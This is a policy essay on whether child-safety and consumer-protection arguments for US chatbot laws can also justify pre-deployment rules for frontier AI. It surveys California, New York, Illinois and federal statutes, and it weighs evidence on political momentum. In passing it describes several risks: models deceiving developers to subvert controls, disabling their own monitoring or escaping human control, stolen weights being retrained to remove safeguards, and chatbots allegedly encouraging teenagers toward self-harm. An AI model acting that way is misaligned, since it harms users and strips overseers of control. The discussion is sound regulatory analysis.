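# Can child-safety and consumer-protection arguments justify safety rules for frontier AI before harm occurs?

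## What harm-based rules and pre-deployment rules each require

Two kinds of safety law for artificial intelligence (AI) have appeared in the United States since 2025. One kind protects chatbot users, especially children, and responds to injuries that have already happened. The other regulates the companies that build the most capable models and addresses dangers that may not have injured anyone yet, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. California enacted one of each in 2025, on September 29 and October 13.

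People disagree about whether the arguments for harm-based rules can also support pre-deployment rules. Some argue that an injured child is evidence that developers release products without adequate checks, and that this lesson also applies to larger dangers. Others argue that such injuries lead to age checks and content filters, which do nothing about weapons or stolen models. A third group rejects most pre-deployment rules and wants the state to act only on demonstrated harm.

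A harm-based rule aims to prevent a repeat of injuries that have already occurred, and its makers cite those injuries to justify it. A pre-deployment rule is a duty that a developer must meet before releasing a model or using it internally, whether or not anyone has been harmed. A single rule can be both, because the first term describes a rule's justification and the second describes its timing.

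A frame is the account of a problem (who is hurt, by what, and who is to blame) used to justify a proposal. When senators presented the federal GUARD Act, a bill on chatbots and minors, the audience included parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues*, 2025). The sponsor of Illinois's law on advanced models had no victims to cite, and argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs" (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*).

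### Chatbots and children: SB 243 and the GUARD Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over many sessions. The definition excludes customer-service bots, narrow video-game characters and simple voice assistants. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes the bill's purpose as addressing emotional manipulation, particularly in how chatbots respond to talk of suicide and self-harm. Most of the duties took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Companion Chatbot Bill*, a guide by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

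Some of those duties are owed to every user. An operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in distress to a crisis line, and it must publish the details. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without such a protocol. So even this law sets a condition that operators must meet before anyone uses the chatbot, though the idea for it came from past injuries.

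SB 243's other duties apply only to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and direct suggestions that they engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require operators to verify age, so a child who gives a false birth date may get none of this protection. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

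SB 243 relies partly on private lawsuits for enforcement. A person who suffers an injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and legal fees.

The GUARD Act is stricter on age. Hawley introduced it on October 28, 2025, and the Judiciary Committee reported an amended version on May 11, 2026, printed in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025). That version would ban minors from using AI companions. Companies would have to freeze every existing account on an AI companion until the user proves they are an adult, check new users in the same way, and repeat the check periodically. Typing in a birth date would not be enough, but an identity document would be, as would age information that a bank, app store or operating system has based on one.

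The bill's disclosure rules cover a wider class of chatbots. These chatbots would have to say at the start of every conversation that they are not human, and they could not claim to be a therapist, doctor or lawyer. The bill would also create two federal offences, each with a fine of up to $250,000. The first is making a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second applies the same test to chatbots that induce minors to suicide, self-harm or violence.

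In committee, the bill moved away from anything like a pre-deployment rule. The introduced version made it an offence to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot in reckless disregard of a risk that it would solicit minors sexually. The reported version drops design and development, and bases the offence on what the chatbot does instead of the risk. It also forbids the Attorney General from writing regulations on the development or general operation of AI systems beyond the bill's own terms. A future administration would find it hard to use the bill to make rules about weapons or stolen models.

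On June 29, 2026, while the bill still awaited a Senate vote, the technology-policy think tank ITIF published *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions*. ITIF objects that the bill would in effect ban chatbots for minors, limiting free speech and parents' ability to use their judgement. The reported text bars minors only from AI companions, but the objection has some force because the definition is broad. A chatbot can qualify if it simulates a sustained relationship and responds to a user's emotional disclosures.

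States have gone beyond notices and crisis lines. New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026) lists the features that operators may no longer offer to minors, including flattery, claims to human emotion and encouragement of secrecy, and notes that operators must check users' ages. Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026) reports that Newsom signed a California law in September 2026 requiring chatbot developers to assess a model's risk to children, show how they tried to remove that risk, and submit to an independent audit. The California law applies the usual tools of pre-deployment regulation, risk assessment and outside audit, to a child-safety problem. Another analysis by the California Legislature describes a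 version of SB 243 that included an audit duty, but the final text left it out.

These statutes supplement older, more general law. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, can use its unfairness standard against practices that cause, or are likely to cause, substantial consumer injury. Courts in negligence cases apply a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.

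### Three precautions against dangers that have not materialised

The second kind of law is concerned with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Three precautions recur in the debate about them.

Capability testing measures whether a model can do dangerous things. Testers give it problems that someone making a weapon or breaking into a computer would have to solve, and judge how much it helps. Because a determined user may find a way around a model's refusal, testers also try to find out what the model could do if it cooperated. The results show what the model is able to do, but not that anyone has used that ability or will.

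Model-weight security protects a trained model's weights, which are its numerical parameters, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor how the copy is used or recall it. Typical measures are limiting which employees can access the files, monitoring for large data transfers, and defending against intruders.

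Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' authority and they cannot promptly stop it. Precautions include narrow permissions, logs of what the system does, human approval for consequential steps and a reliable way to shut it down. Testers may also look for signs that a model deceives the people supervising it.

Weight theft and loss of control can occur before a model has any customers. SB 243 applies to operators who make a companion chatbot available to users, and the GUARD Act applies to companies that offer one to the public, so neither law covers a model that a developer uses only internally.

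### SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). The statute, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. It imposes its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

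The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that encourages one teenager's self-harm does not meet this definition, however serious the injury.

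New York and Illinois have since copied most of the text. Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended version as closely tracking SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on July 6, 2026 and also takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, though some of its main duties start a year later.

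At the centre of all three is a document, the frontier AI framework, which a large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with. In California the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them
- the review of those assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
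- its use of outside evaluators
- the security of unreleased model weights
- the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same list but requires a description "in detail". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's wording and applies the framework duty from January 1, 2028.

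Each law also requires a transparency report before or at release. In it, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public does not see these summaries.

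Incident reports are due within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states shorten this to 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrower than the laws' purpose would suggest. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised is also reportable. The only category that requires no injury is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. This is a precursor incident, a real event smaller than the feared catastrophe that shows part of the path to it. A thief who copied a model's weights but had not yet used them would ordinarily trigger no incident report under any of the three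 laws. The incident-reporting rules in the pre-deployment laws therefore largely apply only after harm, as the chatbot laws do.

From January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and, in New York, people officials can contact. It registers the developer without any finding that the model is safe.

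Of the three, only SB 315 requires an audit. Each year from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor with no financial interest in the company, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the report. California therefore now requires independent audits of chatbot developers to protect children, while SB 53 as enacted requires none for catastrophic risk.

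All of this depends on preemption, which occurs when federal law displaces state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The federal GUARD Act would leave in place state laws that protect chatbot users at least as well as it does. States can also preempt local law. Illinois's SB 315 bars local AI rules and leaves regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

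### Requiring a test and requiring a description of tests

A law requiring full capability testing would specify which danger to measure, who must measure it, what limit applies, and what happens if a model exceeds that limit. SB 53 names the dangers and leaves the rest to the developer. It prescribes no test or pass mark. Developers need no official approval to release a model, and they may publish the transparency report on the same day. They must also describe how they secure model weights, but the statute sets no minimum standard.

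These duties go beyond publication, because the developer must also comply with what it has written. A company breaks the law if its framework promises a certain biological-weapons test before each release and it skips the test. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for this, as for false statements and missing documents. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations. But the company can also rewrite the framework, and if the change is material, it need only publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The legislature says in SB 53's findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but no operative section imposes a duty of care.

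New York's legislature came closer to a rule with a consequence when it passed the RAISE bill in 2025. The bill would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* puts the threshold for critical harm at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended act does not include this prohibition.

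Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats Illinois's audit as a move from transparency to verification. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, which fits the statute better than Morrison Foerster's broader description of it as a safety audit of frontier models. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's requirements and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to test a model or say whether the developer's chosen thresholds are sensible. A developer that faithfully follows a weak framework could therefore pass.

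The two kinds of rule differ more in subject than in severity. Complying with SB 243 would not show whether a chatbot can help a chemist make a nerve agent, and SB 53 contains no duty that would stop the same chatbot from telling a child to keep secrets from her parents.

| | Harm-based rules (SB 243, GUARD Act) | Pre-deployment rules (SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Injuries to users prompt the rule; duties begin when a company offers a chatbot to the public | A foreseeable catastrophe prompts the rule; duties begin with a model above 10^26 training operations, and most apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million |
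| Thing regulated | What the chatbot says and, in the GUARD Act, who may use it | How the developer assesses a model, guards its weights, uses it internally and reports on it |
| Person protected | The user, above all a minor | Anyone a catastrophe might reach, including people who never use the model |
| Evidence relied on | Cases of self-harm, suicide and sexual content involving minors | Developers' own assessments, expert reports and advances in model capabilities |
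| Moment of enforcement | SB 243: a private suit after a violation has injured someone. GUARD Act: at the violation, without proof of injury | California and New York: when a developer omits or falsifies a document, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework, without proof of injury |

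## The case that child-safety and consumer arguments cannot justify frontier rules

The small overlap between SB 243 and SB 53 supports the broader mismatch argument, which holds that injuries to chatbot users cannot justify any pre-deployment rules for frontier models. Its premises are that an injury justifies only a remedy for that injury, that some frontier dangers involve no consumer, and that a catastrophe may occur without earlier cases for regulators to learn from. It often comes with a political argument that child-safety campaigns do produce laws, but that those laws may use up the public pressure frontier rules would need.

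### From injury to remedy

Legislatures that respond to an injury tend to write rules about that injury, as California did with SB 1119, its September 2026 law on risk assessments and audits for chatbots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, cites high-profile incidents in which chatbot users harmed or killed themselves, and describes the bill as a framework for protecting children from these harms. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*, 2026). His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods.

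A legislator who starts from that allegation will look for whatever might have stopped the conversation, such as an age check, a content rule or an alert to his parents. The case gives the legislator no reason to regulate who may copy a model's weights.

The simplest form of the argument, though, would lead us to expect only age gates and content rules, and SB 1119 goes further. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), from July 1, 2027, an operator must complete the risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Past injuries therefore led to a pre-deployment rule. But they also determined what the operator must look for. The assessment covers a defined set of harms to minor users, and the auditor checks whether the operator has complied with the bill.

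*Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, concedes a similar point about proposals to keep emotionally manipulative chatbots away from minors. Such a ban might protect children from one specific risk, but it would do little to protect adults and even less to address wider dangers.

Consumer arguments are also limited because they depend on a relationship between a company and its customers. The company profits from people who cannot inspect its product, so it owes them honest information and reasonable safety. But a model's weights can be stolen, or its developer can lose control of it, before it has any customers, and people killed as a result may never have used the product. A duty not to endanger the public could cover these people, but it would need a justification that doesn't depend on their being consumers.

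### When the first case is the catastrophe

Regulators often write rules by responding to an injury with a remedy, counting later injuries and adjusting the remedy. Chatbot harms are frequent enough for this to work. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) cites at least seven families who have sued OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. It also cites OpenAI's own disclosure that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. Most of those conversations presumably involve no injury, but a company can study them, change how its chatbot responds and see whether the change helps.

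The harm done by learning this way is the number of cases a regulator needs multiplied by the loss in each. If a regulator needs ten cases to write a good rule and each case involves one death, ten people die before the rule exists. Those deaths are terrible, but the rule can still protect everyone who uses the product afterwards. An event that meets SB 53's threshold may kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in the first case alone. In the most extreme cases, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, there might be no later chance to apply the lesson.

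A record without incidents is also weaker evidence about rare events than about common ones. Suppose a catastrophe has a constant 10% chance of happening each year. The chance of five years without one is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Five uneventful years would therefore be more likely than not, even at a level of risk most people would consider intolerable. By contrast, five years without a single suicide among a chatbot's millions of users would be strong evidence that something had changed.

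This first-case argument is a reply to the common demand that regulators deal only with risks that are already real. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public bodies assess risk, discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday and act on the harms AI causes today. If the first case of a danger is itself the loss that regulators want to prevent, they will act too late if they wait for it to occur.

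The argument shows that regulators should not wait for a catastrophe if one is reasonably likely, but it includes no estimate of that likelihood and no specific rule that would prevent the catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI-enabled weapons are far-fetched can accept the whole argument and still reject SB 53. Regulators may also gain some of the experience they lack from precursor incidents, such as a failed attack or a stolen file, which can reveal a weakness without killing anyone.

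If the argument is right, defending frontier rules with stories of injured children is also risky. A campaign that wins by bringing victims to a hearing may lead people to expect victims for every safety law. Opponents of a weapons-testing rule could then object that its supporters have no victims to present.

### A company that obeys every child-safety rule

To see the mismatch, suppose a company offers a popular chatbot and meets every age, content and disclosure duty in the harm-based laws. Suppose it also follows the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a California ballot initiative that OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed in January 2026. The filed text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), sets out such duties in detail.

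The company estimates each user's age and applies protective settings when it cannot tell. Its chatbot regularly reminds children that it is an AI, does not encourage them to keep secrets from their parents, and refers them to help if they mention suicide. Parents can set time limits and switch off the chatbot's memory. Each year the company assesses the risks to children, and an outside auditor checks the results by holding conversations through test accounts. But the company has never tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and any employee can download its weights.

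The initiative requires companies to assess the risk of "severe harm" to a child, which it defines as significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Testers would try to make the chatbot encourage self-harm, but they would have no reason to test for dangerous capabilities such as helping an adult biologist make a virus more transmissible. A lawyer might try to stretch "threats of violence" to cover an attack planned with the chatbot, but the surrounding duties concern what child users see and hear.

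The two kinds of test also use different methods. The child-safety auditor examines the product as a child would use it, with its filters on, while a capability tester also tries to get past those filters.

**Model-weight security.** The initiative restricts the sale of children's personal data, and a careful company would guard that data well. But a child's chat history and a model's weights are different files, and a company can secure one without securing the other. Theft of the weights would also undo much of the company's other work, because age estimation, parental controls and break reminders run in the software around the model, and a thief who copied only the weights would leave them behind.

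**Loss of control.** The initiative excludes any system that a business uses "solely for internal purposes". A company could therefore let an unreleased model write and run code on its own servers, with broad permissions and no reliable way to stop it, and the initiative would not apply. Disclosure would add nothing, since the staff already know they are working with an AI. The initiative requires a channel for parents, teachers and researchers to report incidents, but only those that concern risks to children, so it would not cover an engineer's report that the model had disabled its own monitoring.

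A company above SB 53's thresholds that behaved like this would break that law because it would lack the required framework. That obligation would come only from the frontier law, so complying with child-safety rules would not meet it.

The example shows that obeying child-safety rules does not make a frontier model safe, which is less than the mismatch argument claims. The reasons behind those rules may still apply beyond children. Supporters of safety by design, the principle that companies should build protection into a product before release, think they apply much more widely. To refute them, a defender of the mismatch argument has to show that the reasoning fails for weapons or stolen model weights, and cannot do so by listing what current statutes leave out.

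### Blame, momentum and a patchwork of laws

The political objections concern what happens after a narrow law passes. In *AI & Child Safety*, an essay prompted by a teenager's suicide allegedly linked to ChatGPT, Anton Leicht first argues that age limits do not work online. Children lie about their age, open new accounts or persuade their parents to give them an adult one. Some move to less careful services, as he says happened when Louisiana restricted access to pornography. Downloads of VPNs, which disguise a user's location, rose sharply after Britain introduced its Online Safety Act, and Leicht attributes much of the increase to minors.

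His statement that age gates have failed on every platform required to use them goes beyond this evidence. Circumvention shows that the gates don't stop everyone, but he gives no figures for how many children they keep out.

Leicht's point about blame holds even if the barrier partly works. Once a law requires an age check, a developer that has installed one can say it complied. If a child gets past the check and comes to harm, the developer can blame the child who lied, the parents who lent an account or the school that failed to supervise. The chatbot's design then receives less attention. Leicht expects developers to support narrow child-safety laws partly for this reason, and suspects that OpenAI was already lobbying for them.

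He also argues that politicians act on AI when it touches something voters already care about, and that few subjects move voters as much as harm to children. He thinks developers expect a narrow fix to end the pressure to regulate. Each such fix, he argues, removes a visible problem, so the public pays less attention to the underlying one, which is the power of persuasive machines over their users.

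Leicht wants advocates to use the current attention to child safety to pursue broader policy, rather than avoid the issue. He says this may be one of the better times to lay the foundations for federal laws on frontier AI. He favours a system in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private regulators to work out how developers should meet them. However, he recommends stringent private governance mainly for near-term harms, and most of his essay is about manipulation. Even his broader policy might not cover weapons testing or weight security. His essay is therefore evidence against narrow remedies but only partly supports the mismatch argument.

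Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2024, told Transformer that he was glad policymakers took child safety seriously but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways". Each law would have its own definitions, assessments and audits, and nobody would be responsible for a danger that none of the laws covered.

California's statutes give this some support, because they require audits for risks to children but not for catastrophic risk. Brundage would prefer federal rules that require transparency and auditing of frontier companies' safety and security practices, with risks to children as one of the subjects covered. He accepts that one law can address both child safety and catastrophic risk, but he would start from the developer's practices as a whole rather than from harm to children.

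Some people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, raise a more basic objection in online forum discussions. They think the main obstacle is that the public doesn't understand that companies are trying to build systems more capable than any human, and that no one has a reliable method for controlling such systems. In their view, audiences tend to picture a better version of today's chatbot, and talk of present harms encourages this. Citing a present harm with no link to alignment therefore distracts more than it helps.

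The strength of this objection depends on the policy its holders want. Some favour drastic measures, such as strict limits on private ownership of AI chips or an international pause in development, which voters would be unlikely to accept unless they saw the same danger. One participant acknowledged that the calculation would change if a useful and politically feasible policy needed only a larger coalition. Securing model weights and testing capabilities seem closer to that description, since a voter can support protecting dangerous files without believing that AI will soon be smarter than people. Others in the same discussions want to use the public's many worries about AI to build support for shared goals.

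### The California ballot initiative

The history of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act is one test of the claim about momentum. CalMatters (2026) traces the act to two rival proposals. Common Sense Media filed the first in autumn 2025, soon after Newsom vetoed a chatbot bill the group had written. OpenAI responded in December with a proposal that largely repeated existing law. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals and dropped Common Sense Media's ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

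Common Sense Media (2026) called the merged measure the strongest of its kind in the country. Besides the duties in the worked example, it would have banned advertising targeted at children and required annual independent audits, reported to the Attorney General. The official summary, the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products* (2026), classifies it as an initiative statute, although CalMatters described it as a constitutional amendment. Supporters needed 546,651 valid signatures to put it on the November ballot, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

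Other child-safety and technology groups opposed the measure. In a letter to four legislative committee chairs, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) made eight objections, including that its definition of severe harm left out mental and emotional distress. They also objected that only the Attorney General could enforce it, and that penalties stopped at $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct. In their reading, the measure also appeared to block class actions over harm to children from AI, and it kept audit reports from the public.

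The letter misstates when a company would have to alert parents. It says the company would have to do so only if its system determined that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the filed text requires an alert when an account shows "a material risk" of such harm.

The objection closest to Leicht's concern was that the measure would be hard to change later. Amending it would have taken a supermajority of the legislature, and any amendment would have had to further the measure's purposes. John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told LAist that lawmakers would be unable to return to the issue in a year or two if new dangers appeared. A narrow law that was this hard to amend could have kept the state's child-safety rules close to terms that OpenAI had negotiated.

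The critics wanted the initiative to cover more kinds of harm to children, with more ways to sue and more public information. None of their eight objections concerned weapons, stolen model weights or loss of control. This fits the first step of the mismatch argument, because even a campaign to strengthen the initiative focused on the injuries that had prompted it.

The initiative never became law. On February 12, the advocacy groups Encode AI and Fairplay (2026) welcomed what they described as OpenAI's decision not to go through with it. In March, a coalition that included EPIC was still asking the company to withdraw it fully. Later that month, Common Sense Media endorsed new legislation in its *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026).

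By August 28, OpenAI (2026) was urging Newsom to sign SB 1119, saying the bill built on youth-safety measures the company had long supported, including the initiative. The final law lets a child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for the child, sue the operator, a right the initiative's critics had asked for. The critics did not get public audits, because the law makes any report submitted to the Attorney General confidential.

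OpenAI's conduct matches Leicht's prediction that developers would back narrow child-safety measures. The evidence fits less well with his claim that such measures drain political pressure. The merger did not quiet the critics, and the legislature passed a law that was tougher in at least one important respect, which Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The legislature was evidently still interested in AI issues beyond child safety. One day earlier, Newsom had signed laws to improve oversight of AI companies, with support from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026).

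One state's experience cannot show what would have happened without the child-safety bills, and the oversight laws might have gone further without them. It is also weak evidence about Congress, where frontier rules are part of the bargaining over preemption.

### Experiments on distraction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. All three recruited Americans, and the second also recruited 1,500 people in Britain. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductory texts about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how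 likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but they did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The clearest sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

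These results count against the complaint that talk of extinction makes people forget present harms. The claim about momentum is the reverse, that attention to present harms leads to neglect of catastrophe. One group did read about immediate harms, but the distraction hypothesis that Hoes and Gilardi tested concerns the effect of the existential headlines, and the immediate harms did not include suicides linked to chatbots. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, cites the study in support of a general rule that one worry about AI seldom displaces another. That rule may be true, but the experiments support it only for the effect of existential worries on concern about present harms.

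The study also measured individual opinion, while Leicht is concerned with what legislatures do. A voter can worry about two dangers at once, but a committee has a limited number of hearings, and a governor may feel that one AI bill a year is enough. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

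Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for an advocacy group called the Seismic Foundation, offer more relevant evidence for the other side. They argue from message tests that public concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. But people can be concerned about AI in general without supporting weight security. To test Leicht's claim, researchers would need to tell one group that a child-safety law had just passed, tell another group nothing, and compare their support for frontier rules.

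## The case that child-safety and consumer arguments can justify them

The opposing case rejects the mismatch argument's premise that an injury justifies only a remedy for that injury. An injury can also show how a company decides that a product is ready to sell. If a chatbot reached millions of children before anyone checked how it responds to a suicidal teenager, the failure to check is part of what went wrong, and a legislature that requires that check can require others too.

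### Safety by design

Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer at Common Sense Media, compares AI models to car seats. A new car seat must be tested, he told Transformer, and if the child flies through the window, nobody can use that seat. Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics, prefers to regulate how a company makes a product rather than the harms the product causes, because safety by design also offers some protection against risks that nobody has thought of yet.

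Weiss and Livingstone make different claims. A car-seat test checks protection against a known danger. American manufacturers certify their own seats against a federal standard that simulates a frontal crash at about 30 miles per hour. The test works because engineers know how cars crash and how crashes hurt children, but it would not reveal a danger its designers had overlooked. The comparison supports a duty to test before sale, but it doesn't show what an AI model should be tested for. Livingstone's approach goes further, because a developer that must keep asking how its product could hurt someone may discover a danger that no regulator has listed.

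Weiss also favours red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for harmful things a product can do, and thinks its benefits would extend well beyond children. Transformer suggests that such testing, "if broadly applied", could help prevent the use of models to develop weapons, or a loss of human control over AI. Most of the disagreement is about the condition that testing be broadly applied. Red teams find what they have the skills and instructions to look for. A child psychologist would probably not notice that a model had solved a difficult step in making a nerve agent. Safety by design gives the developer a reason to hire a chemist too, but a law must define harm broadly enough to require it.

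In *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem*, the free-speech group FIRE challenges the comparison between chatbots and physical products. It argues that toymakers can be responsible for choking hazards, but that rules about what a chatbot may tell a child restrict speech. It cites the Supreme Court's 2011 decision against a California law that barred the sale of violent video games to minors.

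This objection applies more to the child-safety rules than to the frontier rules that might follow from them, because a limit on excessive flattery regulates conversation, while a duty to protect model weights from theft or to measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack does not. The objection would also apply to a law that barred releasing a model because of the information it might give users.

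### AB 1064: from audits to a veto

California nearly wrote Weiss's comparison into law. In February 2025, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1064, the Leading Ethical AI Development for Kids Act, in partnership with Common Sense Media. The bill would have set up a state board to assess and regulate AI technologies used by children, according to her office's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces Groundbreaking Bill to Regulate AI Use for Children* (2025).

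The April text, preserved in AGORA's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act April 2025* (2025), covered AI systems that were intended for children or that children were highly likely to use, as well as systems that processed children's personal information or were applied directly to a child, such as software for grading pupils. Developers would have had to assess each product's risks and submit the results to the board, whose rules would have sorted products into four risk levels. High-risk products would have needed assessments before and after deployment. From July 2028, products would also have needed independent audits, on a schedule that depended on their risk.

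The bill defined risk broadly, requiring developers to consider "known or reasonably foreseeable risks to children", including any significant harm to a child's health or safety. The board could arguably have told the makers of general-purpose chatbots to test for biological-weapons capability, because a pandemic started with a chatbot's help would kill children too. But the bill's own examples were chatbots that offer therapy or encourage harmful attachment, systems that score children's behaviour, and software that decides school admissions. Given those examples, the board would have had little reason to start with biological weapons.

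The restrictions would not have suited weapons risks either. Developers would have had to take reasonable steps to keep children from using a prohibited product, but adults could have kept using it. This makes sense for a manipulative companion chatbot, but not for a model that could help an adult build a weapon. The text also did not require developers to secure model weights, and it would usually not have covered a model used only by the developer's staff.

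The legislature then narrowed the bill in stages. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* (2025), supporters said Bauer-Kahan accepted cuts in the Assembly Appropriations Committee because of the state's budget problems. By July, the definition in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis focused more on companion chatbots that might manipulate a child or foster harmful attachment. Amendments on September 5 limited the bill to companion chatbots and removed its protections for whistle-blowers.

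The bill that reached Governor Newsom did not require audits. It barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating. Weiss called this version "watered-down", but it had moved closer to frontier regulation in one respect, because it depended on what a chatbot could do, as capability testing does, rather than on what it had already done.

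This wording also helped the bill's opponents. An industry coalition argued that the definition of a companion chatbot included general-purpose models, that nobody could separate a chatbot from the model underneath it, and that companies might comply only by excluding everyone under 18. Newsom's message, printed in the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), gave a similar reason for the veto, that such broad restrictions might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use of these products. He did not object to audits or to testing before release. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a lobbying campaign by technology companies for the bill's defeat.

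The veto is therefore weak evidence against pre-deployment testing, but it does show that such rules are hard to draft. No developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never give a dangerous answer. A rule that barred models "foreseeably capable" of helping to make a weapon would have the same problem, because a model that teaches chemistry gives some help. A workable rule needs a threshold, such as a limit on how much more a novice can achieve with the model than with a textbook and a search engine.

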